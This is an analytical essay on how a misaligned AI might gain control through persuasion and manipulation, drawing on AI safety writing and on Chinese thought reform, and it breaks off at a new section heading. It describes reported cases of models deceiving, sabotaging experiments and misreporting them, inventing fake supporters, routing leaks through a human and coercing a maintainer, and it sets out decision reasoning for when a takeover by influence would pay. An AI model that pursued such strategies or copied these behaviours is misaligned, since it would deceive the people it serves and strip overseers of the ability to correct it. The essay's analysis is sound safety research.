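# AI Takeover by Influence Rather Than Force: What Thought Reform and Cult Recruitment Show

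## What it means to lose control through influence

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more artificial intelligence systems gain control over a society's institutions and people cannot take it back. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, have discussed this possibility for more than two decades. In most popular versions, the system uses force: it breaks into computers, takes over weapons or factories, and overpowers anyone who resists. In a less familiar version, people with authority give the system what it needs because it has changed what they believe, want or will agree to do.

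In his essay *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the ends their makers intend), gives an example of losing control by force. When officials discover that an automated law enforcement system has been behaving badly and try to decommission it, it abruptly starts seizing resources and defending itself.

Suppose instead that the same system never resists anyone. It has written good briefings for the police commissioner for two years. When an auditor recommends shutting it down, the commissioner asks it for a briefing on the audit. The briefing is courteous and every sentence is true, but it omits the auditor's best evidence and proposes a larger role for the system during the review. The commissioner signs the proposal. If the system had seized control by force, everyone would know that something had gone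 wrong, but here they see only a valid, signed authorisation.

### Terms and hard cases

A misaligned AI pursues ends that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. It need not be malicious or conscious. A system that has learned to keep itself running, or to seek approval, is misaligned if its developers wanted something else. Influence means changing what people believe, want or do through communication or relationship, without physical force. This includes teaching, advertising and most of friendship, so the important distinctions are between kinds of influence.

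Persuasion is influence by reasons or information that a person can inspect and reject. Manipulation deceives a person or bypasses their judgement. Coercion secures an action by a threat or by removing the acceptable alternatives. Any of these may produce compliance or conversion. Compliance is doing what someone asks, whatever one privately believes. Conversion is a change of belief or loyalty that lasts after the pressure is gone. The commissioner has at least complied. We could tell whether he has also converted only if the briefings stopped, and the difference may hardly matter for the system's purposes, since his signature transfers authority whatever he thinks. Disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to judge for themselves, decide and correct course, and it can happen to one person or to a society.

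The briefing on the audit is hard to classify under these definitions. The commissioner can check each sentence, but he cannot see what was left out. Jones and Bergen's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), which reviews research on persuasion by language models (the systems behind chatbots), gives the selective use of facts as an example of why there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion. Nobody objects when a barrister is one-sided, because the court knows the barrister's role and hears the other side. The commissioner, however, takes his briefing for a full account, and the system's success depends on that mistake. The briefing is therefore manipulative even though every assertion in it is true, because the system deceives him about the role it is filling. Manipulation can also work through a person's reasoning. A candidate who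 feigns piety gives religious voters a reason to support him and counts on them to reason from it.

A bribe is another kind of influence. If the system offered the commissioner money, he would understand the offer and could refuse it, so it would not be manipulation or coercion. It would not be persuasion in the sense just given either, because the money would give him no reason to think that the system ought to stay. If he accepted, he would comply without changing his beliefs. An AI with funds could gain a good deal of authority this way without being better at argument than anyone else.

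The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* includes among manipulative tactics a case similar to threatening to withdraw a service, in which a man makes it clear that he will sulk or end the friendship unless a woman does as he wishes. The entry calls this emotional blackmail. By the definitions above it is a threat, and so a mild form of coercion. Whether a hint that an AI service may stop is also coercive depends largely on what the person would have left, and the wording alone does not settle it. The hint is ordinary bargaining if the commissioner can buy an equivalent product next week, but it coerces him if every patrol car in the city depends on the system and no replacement exists.

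The hardest case is advice that nobody checks. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that it will usually be in people's interest to trust what a capable AI tells them. The post therefore rejects the picture of the AI as a salesman and says the real question is whether people notice when something is off and care enough to pursue it. Advice that a person could inspect but never does is formally persuasion. One way to sort such cases is to ask whether the system would give the same advice if it expected a check. If not, it is manipulating the person by exploiting the lapse. A system that passes this test has manipulated nobody, but it can still leave people disempowered, because a commissioner who has approved two years of sound advice unread may no longer be able to tell when the advice turns bad.

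Official definitions have the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped produce, defines manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding". It contrasts this with rational persuasion, which uses honest and rational arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. The report calls the distinction contentious in practice because researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence. Emotional blackmail shows one source of the disagreement, since its victim is fully aware of what is going on and a definition based on awareness has difficulty covering it.

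The dispute has practical consequences. A developer who wants to monitor a model for manipulative output must first define it, and Bengio and colleagues warn that measures against manipulation will probably also restrict useful educational, emotional and commercial applications. The dispute also affects how to interpret experiments. Researchers commonly tell a person or a model to change somebody's opinion and then measure the shift in agreement. Jones and Bergen point out that a persuader given such instructions is likely to mix rational and manipulative methods. Researchers therefore can't tell from the shift alone how much of the influence the person would have accepted on reflection.

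### How the idea developed

Around 2002, a common proposal for handling a dangerous AI was to keep it in sealed hardware, with only a text channel to its programmers. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002), an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, answered that a mind far above the human level would talk its way out. When sceptics said they could not imagine any words that would persuade them, he offered to play the AI in a private chat, with a sceptic as gatekeeper. The gatekeeper could resolve beforehand to refuse. The conversation would last at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if the gatekeeper had not let him out by the end. Nathan Russell, in March 2002, and David McFadzean, in July, both let him out. The players agreed to keep the conversations secret.

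After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote a protocol for future games that draws some of the same boundaries as the definitions above. The AI player may promise the gatekeeper anything within the fiction but may not offer him anything of real value. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI is released does not count, since he must free it voluntarily. The gatekeeper may use logic, illogic or flat refusal to resist, provided he keeps talking. He must also decide alone, without consulting friends or making the AI address a committee, so he lacks two protections that a real official would normally have.

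Yudkowsky's later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008) reports three more games, played after people began to offer stakes of thousands of dollars. He won one and lost two. He had won both earlier games, in which the gatekeeper lost only $10 or $20 by yielding. Five games are far too few to establish a trend, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". If the players are telling the truth, the games refute the claim that no determined person could be persuaded through a text channel. An actual AI might succeed more or less often than Yudkowsky did, because he played the AI himself and his opponents were volunteers who had sought out the bet.

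*Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of a chapter from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. They are social manipulation, intelligence amplification, strategising, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Social manipulation would help the AI escape human control, win support and encourage the actions it favours. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. In his scenario, manipulation prepares the way for force. The AI pretends to be nice during a covert phase and drops the pretence when it can act openly, perhaps by killing everyone. The summary also records an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly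 large gain in power and suggested that a superintelligence might stand to humans as an elephant stands to a mouse.

Christiano's essay describes a takeover that may not need an open phase. AI systems seek influence because training happened to favour that behaviour. Early on, they gain it by being useful and looking innocuous, for instance by making reasonable policy recommendations so that more people consult them. This may still end in a violent breakdown, but leaders may instead discover one day that they are only nominally in charge and their institutions no longer obey them. Christiano writes that such "bloodless revolutions" are possible if the systems operate legally, or by manipulation and deception. The soldiers, engineers and accountants who carry out such a revolution could all be human.

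Other writers then considered persuasion by AI that has no plan of its own. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, discussed software that would find the most convincing arguments for any conclusion and any audience. He expected gradual progress, improving defences and a moderate decline in society's ability to work out what is true, and he explicitly did not expect AI to drive the world insane. Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) focused more on long relationships than on clever arguments. She argued that people have good reason to resist a stranger in a short exchange, but that a companion or assistant they consult for months might sway them about as much as a charismatic partner does. She guessed that persuasion, considered separately from misalignment, was perhaps a tenth as large a problem as the standard alignment dangers. She regarded manipulation as just one of several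 tools available to an AI capable of long-range strategy.

### Two neighbouring threats

Much of the writing on AI and manipulation is about people who use AI to manipulate others, such as criminals who use generated text to extract money and political actors who use it to spread extremist views. Bengio and colleagues mostly discuss this kind of misuse, but they separately consider the possibility that manipulative output could help AI systems evade oversight. They reproduce an example of such evasion from 2024. Researchers told Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus to defend its goal at all costs, then let it see that its operators planned to replace it. When a message from "management" asked how a copy of the model had ended up on another server, the model decided in its private reasoning to be vague and redirect attention, and in its reply it claimed not to know. Because the researchers had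 supplied the goal, the episode is evidence of what the model could do under instruction, but much weaker evidence of what it would do unprompted.

Evidence about persuasion applies easily both to people misusing an AI system and to a system pursuing its own aim, because a paragraph can change a reader's mind whether a person or the system intended it to. Remedies transfer less easily, since banning a malicious customer addresses misuse but does nothing about a system whose aim is its own.

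The other related idea is "gradual disempowerment", a term from Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) for a process in which people lose control without any system planning it. Economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people's work and participation, and that incentive weakens as AI takes over the work. The first half of *What failure looks like* describes a similar process. Trial and error makes machines very good at things that are easy to measure, such as persuading someone, but helps much less with things that are hard to measure, such as helping that person find out what is true. In this scenario, investors are surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have had an impact, and there may never be a point when people agree that things have gone wrong.

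Manipulation can be widespread in such a world without any AI trying to take over. The difference should appear when people try to take authority back. In a planless process, competition and habit get in the way, while a misaligned system with an aim would adapt its influence to the attempt. In practice, the two cases are hard to separate. Christiano expects large repairs to meet opposition even in the planless version, and he sees no clean line between a system whose measurable target no longer matches what people want and one that never pursued the target. Current training adds intermediate cases. Bengio and colleagues note that learning from users' ratings may reward a model for manipulating them. Such a model is misaligned by the definition above, but it need not have any plan beyond getting the next good rating.

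### Why earlier attempts to control people are evidence

Experiments with AI systems are short. In the representative studies that Bengio and colleagues tabulate, exposure ranges from a single static text to a thirty-minute session, and most of the studies measure opinions. A takeover by influence would require people to keep giving up something important for months or years while colleagues objected. No ethics board would approve an experiment like that, but people have tried to do it to one another through cult recruitment and thought reform, the Chinese Communist programme of confession, criticism and re-education that is popularly called "brainwashing", though the term is disputed. The organisers had strong motives and plenty of time, and some of them controlled nearly everything their subjects saw and heard. Their subjects had the same kind of minds that an AI would have to influence.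 If such efforts seldom produced lasting loyalty, anyone who expects a chatbot to produce it needs to explain what advantage it would have over these organisers.

Some differences between an AI and a captor or cult might give the AI more influence, but others give it less. An AI does not hold its user captive, so the user can close the window, sleep, and talk to a sister about it in the morning, which a prisoner could not. An AI also does not come with a human group, whereas a recruit to a cult gains housemates, a shared vocabulary and people whose disappointment he can see.

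A model can keep trying to persuade someone for longer than a human recruiter can, and it can reach far more people. A recruiter gets tired or bored and has other people to see, whereas a model can return to a subject on the four-hundredth evening as calmly as on the first. OpenAI's assistant ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, up from 200 million a year before, according to Bengio and colleagues. Winning over one person in a thousand would be a poor result for a human recruiter, but at that rate the copies of a single model, talking to all those users at once, would win over 700,000. The copies also share their weaknesses, and one user who publishes a damning transcript puts everyone else who talks to the same model on guard.

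## The argument that a misaligned AI would choose influence

The argument that a misaligned AI would work through people, when it might instead try to overpower them, rests on five premises:

1. The system has ends that people would reject, and it can plan for them.
2. Taking power openly would risk detection and shutdown.
3. The system can move enough people, or the right ones.
4. The change in those people lasts until nobody can reverse the transfer of power.
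5. Nobody notices and stops it in time.

All five premises must hold. If each were 80% likely and independent, the conclusion would be about 33% likely. But they are not independent. A system persuasive enough to satisfy premise 3 is probably also good at hiding what it is doing, which makes premise 5 more likely. Premises 2 and 3 make each other less likely, since an AI that can win over a government may also be able to do without one. Evidence from thought reform, cults and persuasion experiments bears mainly on premises 3 to 5, which later sections test. Premises 1 and 2 come first because they concern the system itself, namely its goals and its reasons for avoiding force.

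### The memetic cocoon

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a 2025 forum post, develops this argument in detail. "Memetic" refers to ideas that spread from person to person, and the cocoon is the layer of human supporters that protects an AI while people could still switch it off. The post describes a period when an AI understands history, power and psychology at least as well as able people do, and has permission to talk to a great many people. During this period, seizing physical infrastructure is either beyond the AI or too dangerous to try, and no sudden jump in ability is about to make the attempt safe.

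In this window the AI is vulnerable because it is too large to run outside a handful of data centres, and any copy that could run elsewhere would be much less capable. If it tried to build a drone factory, the project would be conspicuous before it could defend itself. The AI could try to win over the few employees who can switch it off, but the company might split unless it won them all at about the same time, and a legislature or a foreign state could still step in. The AI therefore tries to make its shutdown unwelcome to as many people as possible, and pursues its real ends later.

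The result would look more like a political movement than mass hypnosis. The company that runs the AI earns money from engaged users, so it is slow to interfere. Devoted followers recruit others, and democratic societies protect their right to do so. Once the movement is large, anyone who wants to curb the AI also has to confront its supporters. The AI also puts different messages for different audiences in the same material. True believers find something close to a religion in it, while more reflective people read it as a metaphor for an economic and emotional partnership with machines. The most sophisticated readers take it to mean that the AI will win anyway and they had better help.

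This last message is a forecast that comes true if enough people act on it, as a rumour about a failing bank can. Unlike the others, it gives its audience no reason to think that the AI's victory would be good. An official who cooperates because of it has complied without converting, and he would probably stop as soon as the forecast looked doubtful. The movement could then rely on such officials less than on its other supporters, even though the officials have the most authority.

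The post's author concedes that the scenario depends on slow progress. An AI that went quickly from swaying opinion to seizing infrastructure without risk would have no reason to spend years building a movement. The author replies that there is certainly a gap between the two abilities, because gifted people have won over whole populations although none of them could have hacked all the world's infrastructure. But the argument also needs AI to stay in that gap for a long time, and the author offers only possible obstacles that might keep it there, such as a dead end in the design of current models, or containment good enough to stop an AI from improving itself. A commenter adds a legal limit on the computing power used in training. Such a limit would lengthen the gap and also give a persuasive AI something to campaign against.

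The scenario also assumes that one AI is far ahead of the rest, which is harder to defend. If several companies have comparable systems and some route to power is quicker than persuasion, an AI that patiently gathers supporters will probably lose to one that takes the quicker route. The author, who credits this objection to Vladimir Nesov, replies that the same technical obstacles would confine the strongest systems to the largest data centres. But several companies own such data centres, so this doesn't show that one AI would dominate. The post also scores how far present conditions favour the threat, from 0 (they prevent it) to 10. It gives 8 to how unthinkable a shutdown would be, 3 each to the abilities to plan and to influence, and only 2 to the dominance of one AI. Though the author calls the scores highly subjective, the last one implies that a main condition of the scenario is largely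 missing.

Another objection is that building a movement might be as risky as seizing power by force. The author answers that people are much less alert to shifts in ideas than to open threats, and doubts that an AI would ever run out of safe steps that move opinion slightly. Each step may carry little risk, but the risks add up over the whole sequence. A company can store and compare conversations, and a slight lean in one direction is easier to find across a million of them than in one.

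### When influence is the better bet

Whether an AI would prefer influence depends on how its prospects compare with those of its other options. A framework from the AI safety literature gives three requirements for a deliberate takeover attempt. First, the AI must be able to plan, keep to its plans, and include takeover among the options it considers. Second, it must care about some outcome in the world over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and be useful. An AI that wants only to fetch a coffee within five minutes has no use for a ten-year plan. Third, it must expect to do better by attempting a takeover than by taking the best option that leaves people in charge, after accounting for the chance of failure and any aversion to the means, such as lying.

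This last requirement can be written as an inequality. Let S be the value of success to the system, F the value of failure, and B the value of behaving well. Trying is worthwhile if the chance of success is greater than (B − F) / (S − F). Suppose S is 100, B is 60, and a failed attempt to take power by force ends in deletion, so F is 0. Force is then worth trying only if its chance of success is above 60%. Now suppose an AI caught manipulating officials is only corrected and carries on, so F is 50. Influence is then worth trying if its chance of success is above 20%.

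These numbers are invented, but they show how premise 2 can favour influence even when influence is less likely to work. The premise also depends on how people respond. If developers retrained a manipulative system until it lost its original ends, F would fall back towards 0 and influence would lose most of its advantage. Such trade-offs matter little in older arguments about AI takeover, where the AI is assumed to be so powerful that it would almost certainly succeed by one route or another, but they determine whether the weaker AI of the cocoon scenario would choose influence.

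Influence also requires a stronger version of premise 1 than force does, because it takes longer. Building a movement or getting a series of officials to rely on one's advice may take years, and developers now replace their models within months. A model with such a plan would have to care about what happened after it was replaced and count on later models to continue the plan.

### Open advocacy and human proxies

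Katja Grace, who studies the future effects of AI, doubts that a system with unusual values would need to hide them. In *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, she points out that people's tastes and customs change all the time and that anyone may try to change them. Her example is an AI that wants things to have red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could design a logo, coin a slang word, or bring the idea up with the billions of people it talks to. Grace guesses that such efforts would achieve more than staying silent and betting on total control later, for any creature more powerful than she is but unable to take over the world. She also doesn't see why total control should be worth disproportionately more than a small share. Taking over 1% of the world might yield something like 1% of the future in expectation.

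If she is right, we should expect AI systems to scheme less, since their efforts would be visible. We should also expect strong attempts to change human values well before any AI could seize power, and she thinks these attempts could be very bad. She is tentative about all this. Perhaps only superficial values would shift, and if people enjoy using symbols that also please an AI, it is not obvious that anyone is worse off.

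Her example suits her argument because people would lose almost nothing by accepting red stripes. Premise 1 is about ends that people would reject, and an AI that announced such an end would give its developer a reason to retrain it. Some of the methods Grace lists are also covert, such as subtly taking the AI's values for granted in conversation and implying that elites hold them. These methods are manipulation by the definitions used here, and they are much harder to spot than a blog post. Her argument is strongest for systems whose preferences are odd but tolerable. It does not refute premise 2 for a system that would lose by being candid.

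*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another forum post, argues that an AI only a little more persuasive than people could take over a state. It responds to a friend of the author who held that the market for power is mostly efficient, because people notice new ways of gaining power, adapt to them and push back. The post replies that Bonaparte, Lenin and Hitler took over states anyway, and that an AI could pick human proxies and help them do the same. A dictator with powers like theirs could order whatever construction the AI needed to manage without people. The post answers the suggestion that these men were lucky by pointing out that Lenin failed for years until war gave him an opening, and that an AI could also wait, backing many proxies and shifting its support to those who made progress. It names the heads of AI companies as the first targets, because they are disposed to think well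 of systems they helped create and their products reach a large part of the world's software.

Backing many proxies increases the AI's risk of exposure, which the post leaves out. If an AI backed a hundred independent proxies, each with a 1% chance of taking power, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. But if each also had a 5% chance of exposing the AI, at least one would almost certainly do so. Ordinary conspirators may survive the loss of a member, but proof that an AI was sponsoring a coup would threaten the AI itself.

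One commenter argued that evolution has optimised humans far more for persuasion than for mathematics, which leaves an AI less room to surpass them at persuasion. Another asked what an AI that still needed people to run civilisation would do with its new power. One reply was that it would convince everyone that the alignment problem was solved, speed up the deployment of robots and then take over. The post's author expects far quicker paths to power to exist, and discusses human proxies mainly to show that even the slow path is open. This matters for premise 2 because the historical cases make influence look attractive to an AI that has no better option, but they cannot establish whether a future AI will be in that position.

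### Ends supplied by training and by tasks

Training on users' ratings can reward manipulation, as Bengio and colleagues warn. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this happening in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that was initially safe and mostly unobjectionable, and trained it further to win approval from users played by other models. Within a few rounds, it was telling customers that failed bookings had gone through and encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal.

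In a further experiment, the researchers made only a small minority of the simulated therapy users, as few as 2%, respond well to this encouragement. These users' background details suggested gullibility or dependence on the chatbot, while everyone else's suggested independence. The model learned to tell the two groups apart, and encouraged the susceptible users in their harmful wishes while giving the others proper advice. Adding safety training or filtering out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation.

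The experiments involved no human participants, and the researchers call one of their settings unrealistic. The conversations lasted one or two turns and the training rewarded immediate approval, so the model had no occasion to plan far ahead. It still learned to choose its targets as a careful strategist would. One of the two parts of premise 1, the end and the planning, can therefore be present without the other.

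In July 2026 a far stronger model tried to manipulate a real person, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given several of them the task of retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The institute had left internet access open and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, which was standard in its tests at the time. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions against real people and organisations, spread over 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. It overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

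In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. It then invented several people and used them to press for approval from the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Inventing supporters was clearly manipulation because it deceived the maintainer about who was asking.

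However, the model was pursuing the goal AISI had given it. AISI had misconfigured some of the runs, so the model wrongly believed it could not solve the challenge without going out of bounds, but it also went out of bounds in runs where it had the instructions it needed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and similar incidents to two alignment failures, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. This supports a weaker claim than premise 1, that a model may pursue an acceptable goal by means people would reject. The case doesn't fit premise 2 very well either, because Mythos 5 was already attacking and used influence to get past the one person who could block it, not as a safer substitute for an attack.

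One possible excuse is that the model took the maintainer for a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the episode, with a simulated internet, from just before the model submitted its code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25. Yet when they stopped and asked it directly, about four of the additions were enough for it to say, more often than not, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person.

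Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that real people would be harmed. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, because its bad inferences all favoured continuing. For instance, it often concluded that the maintainer was an AI after finding a file showing that the maintainer's project used an AI coding assistant. The schemer of the classic argument knows what it is doing and hides it, whereas Mythos 5 may be closer to an employee who has talked himself into believing that the rules do not apply today. Such a system can manipulate people without any hidden ambition, and its answers about right and wrong are a poor guide to how it will act.

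The researchers then ran eight models through 100 other simulated cybersecurity challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while none of the other six did so in more than 8%. Claude models newer than Mythos 5 did so in 0 to 1% of runs. They also recognised far more often that someone might be testing their alignment, so the researchers cannot say whether the newer models are better behaved or only warier. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it stated in its reasoning that the results it saw were fabricated.

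### What models do after people overrule them

Premise 2 is that an AI will avoid open confrontation when it expects to lose. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested models in simulated workplaces where the model had already objected openly and lost. In one of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro disapproved of an experiment on another model, and the project lead overruled it. Gemini reasoned privately that if it cancelled the experiment, the team would notice and restart it, so it had to intervene subtly. It altered the experiment so that nothing would happen, then reported a success. Gemini interfered covertly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in eight others. Only one of the eleven other models tested in this scenario acted covertly, in a single run.

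Gemini's reasoning matches premise 2 almost word for word, but it led to sabotage and a misleading report, with no attempt to change anyone's mind about the experiment. In a variant of the scenario where the lead caught Gemini, it planned to confess and appeal to her conscience, hoping that the resulting investigation would halt the work. It turned to influence there only after concealment had failed. Gemini also remarked in 12 of the 20 main runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model, so it could behave differently in a real laboratory.

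Another of the simulations is closer to a takeover by influence, because the model got a person to do what it could not do itself. Lynch and colleagues placed Claude Opus 4.5, under the name Atlas, in a fictional team at Anthropic. Atlas found evidence that the company was about to publish a false claim about the safety of a new model. It raised the matter with colleagues and then with the leadership, who said they had seen the evidence and were going ahead. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) reported from the transcripts that a simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, overruled Atlas. Atlas accepted the decision at first. After the launch, a colleague resigned and the evidence disappeared from the shared drive. Atlas then tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message.

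Atlas then turned to Jenny, a junior researcher who was worried but afraid of losing her job. It gave her the evidence, told her researchers elsewhere were relying on the false claim, and listed ways a human could get the information out. It warned her of the risks, said it would not ask her to sacrifice her career, and promised her every document it had if she decided to act. Finally, it drafted a question for outside researchers, worded at her request to look like routine curiosity about methods, and she posted it. Under the script, no human character could suggest going outside the company, so this strategy came from the model.

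Most of what Atlas told Jenny was true, and she could check it. By the definitions used here, this was largely persuasion, and only the disguised question was clearly deceptive. But the leadership whose decision Atlas was undoing could not inspect its reasons. Atlas lacked permission to contact outsiders and got around the restriction through someone who had it. A misaligned system that wanted money, access or a signature could use the same approach. Many people would endorse Atlas's goal in this case, and its instructions had told it to do the right thing "even when it's hard". Lynch told the Bureau he worries that a later system might act the same way for selfish reasons.

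Maury Shenk, who runs an alignment company, told the Bureau that researchers can set up such scenarios to produce a particular outcome, and that Anthropic seems to have an incentive to present language models as dangerous. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately looked for failures and adjusted their scenarios as they went. They ran this scenario 20 times on each of 13 models. Claude Opus 4.7 itself leaked confidential information in three runs, and no other model did so more than once. They had no reliable way to count how often a model coached a person to leak it, which is the behaviour that bears most directly on takeover by influence.

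A cruder case has already happened outside any test. Lynch and colleagues recall that an autonomous agent known as MJ Rathbun tried to coerce the human maintainer of a software library after he rejected a single contribution from it. The agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

There is much less evidence for the long-range planning in premise 1. AISI dates its entire July incident to between 25 and 28 July, and the simulated office scenarios each took place in a single session. The closest thing to a plan that outlasted one run came from an agent in the AISI tests. It left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these, but their cooperation still served the assigned task.

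In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models working as coding assistants would sabotage safety research, and confirmed no instances. A model with a patient plan would have good reason to behave well in such a test, so the result cannot rule out such a plan, but it is not evidence of one either. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty.

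## Thought reform in China and Korea: obedience without lasting belief

After taking power in 1949, the Chinese Communists ran thought reform in schools, offices and prisons, trying to change the beliefs of an entire population. During the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, they also tried a version of it on captured American and other United Nations troops. Some of these men confessed to germ warfare they had never waged, and a few civilians released from Chinese prisons praised the government that had locked them up. Many people in the West concluded that the Communists had learned to control minds, and called this "brainwashing", a word Edward Hunter had introduced in 1950. According to Massimo Introvigne's *Brainwashing*, Hunter was a CIA agent whose work as a journalist was a cover, and the agency promoted the idea in a massive propaganda effort.

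Several researchers who studied the released prisoners looked for a method that could install beliefs in unwilling people, and none found one. If the Communists had found such a method, an AI might find it too, and it would then be easy to grant the third premise of the argument for takeover by influence, that the system can move enough people.

### From arrest to re-education

*Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (Lifton, 1961) describes the process in detail. Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist, interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese intellectuals in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955. Thirteen of the Westerners were missionaries, and the others included businessmen, doctors and journalists. The Chinese authorities had held the Westerners for one to five years, usually on flimsy charges of spying. Lifton met many of them within days of their release and typically spent 15 to 20 hours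 with each.

One of them was Charles Vincent, a French doctor who had practised in China for twenty years. His interrogators began by attacking his identity, telling him that he was not really a doctor and that his profession was a cover for something else. When prisoners protested that they were doctors or priests, officials treated this as further resistance and renewed the attack. They kept Vincent in chains, and his cellmates joined in the accusations.

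*Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination of "Enemies of the State"* (Hinkle and Wolff, 1956) describes how these cells worked. About eight prisoners shared a room barely large enough for them to lie down. When a man came back from an unsatisfactory interrogation, the others stood round him for hours, shouting at him to confess. The guards usually obeyed prison regulations against torture, but they left the violence to the inmates, who might beat a man, take his food or keep him awake. Each inmate had a strong reason to take part, because he had to prove his own reform by breaking down somebody else.

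Officials also made prisoners denounce their friends and colleagues. In Lifton's view, each denunciation cut a prisoner off further from his former life and tied him more closely to his captors. Many prisoners came close to collapse. One spent six weeks planning his suicide, and another hallucinated voices coaching his accountant to testify against him.

Around this point the captors often turned kind. On Christmas Day, one priest was taken to see his judge in a sunlit room with no guard, and was offered cigarettes and tea. The judge said that the priest's treatment had been too bad, and that a really good confession would close the case. Vincent's captors relented after two months. They still wanted a confession just as much, but now they showed him how to produce one.

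The confessions usually began with lurid inventions and ended with real events, which the prisoner had learned to describe as crimes. A priest whom Lifton calls Father Luca came to believe some of his own inventions. He produced millions of words of self-accusation, but his final confession was two short paragraphs about two offences that the officials had apparently chosen at the start. They put him through this because they wanted him to accuse himself and mean it.

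Prisoners spent the rest of their sentences in re-education. According to Hinkle and Wolff, formal lectures could take up 56 hours a week, and group discussion and self-criticism filled the remaining time. Instructors often argued from the prisoner's own values. One asked a priest whether he believed in serving others. When the priest said he did, the instructor asked who had made his bed and swept his floor at the mission. A servant had done both, and the instructor remarked that the priest had not lived up to his doctrine very well.

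Taken alone, this exchange is persuasion by this report's definitions, because the priest could inspect the argument and reject it. But he could not leave, and rejecting it would have prolonged his ordeal. Schein, Schneier and Barker write in *Coercive Persuasion* (1961) that such prisoners "were coerced into allowing themselves to be persuaded".

Edgar Schein, the psychologist who led that study, divided the process into three stages, using terms from the psychologist Kurt Lewin. In unfreezing, pressure destroys a person's confidence in his beliefs and in himself until he wants to change. In changing, he takes up new beliefs, largely from people he has come to identify with, such as cellmates further along in their reform. In refreezing, the new beliefs become part of his character because the people around him keep confirming them. Release from prison would interrupt this last stage, since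 a freed man goes home to people who confirm his old beliefs.

Chinese intellectuals went through a similar sequence without being imprisoned. In 1951 the premier, Chou En-lai, opened a national campaign with a five-hour speech to about 3,000 professors and university administrators. Study groups then formed across the country, and many professors denounced their own pasts in the newspapers. The organisers were fellow Chinese who appealed to patriotism, and a student who accepted the new beliefs could expect a future in the new society, unlike a foreign priest. Lifton regarded the programme for prisoners of war in Korea as an export version, much less powerful than either programme in China.

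From his interviews he drew eight themes of what he calls totalism, the meeting of an extreme ideology with people's own all-or-nothing tendencies:

1. Milieu control: leaders control what people hear, read and say, and try to reach their private thoughts as well.
2. Mystical manipulation: leaders stage events and emotions so that they seem spontaneous and appear to serve a higher purpose.
3. The demand for purity: members divide the world into absolute good and absolute evil, and must keep purging themselves of the evil.
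4. The cult of confession: members owe the group all their secrets, and sometimes confess to things they never did.
5. The sacred science: nobody may question the doctrine, which its guardians present as both holy and scientifically exact.
6. Loading the language: stock phrases such as "bourgeois mentality" bring thinking about a hard question to an end.
7. Doctrine over person: anyone whose memories contradict the doctrine must revise the memories.
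8. The dispensing of existence: the group decides who counts as one of "the people" and who has no right to exist.

Lifton offered the eight themes as criteria for judging any environment, but they do not measure how well it changes people's beliefs. A prison could have all eight, and most of its inmates could still go home unconvinced.

### Old police methods

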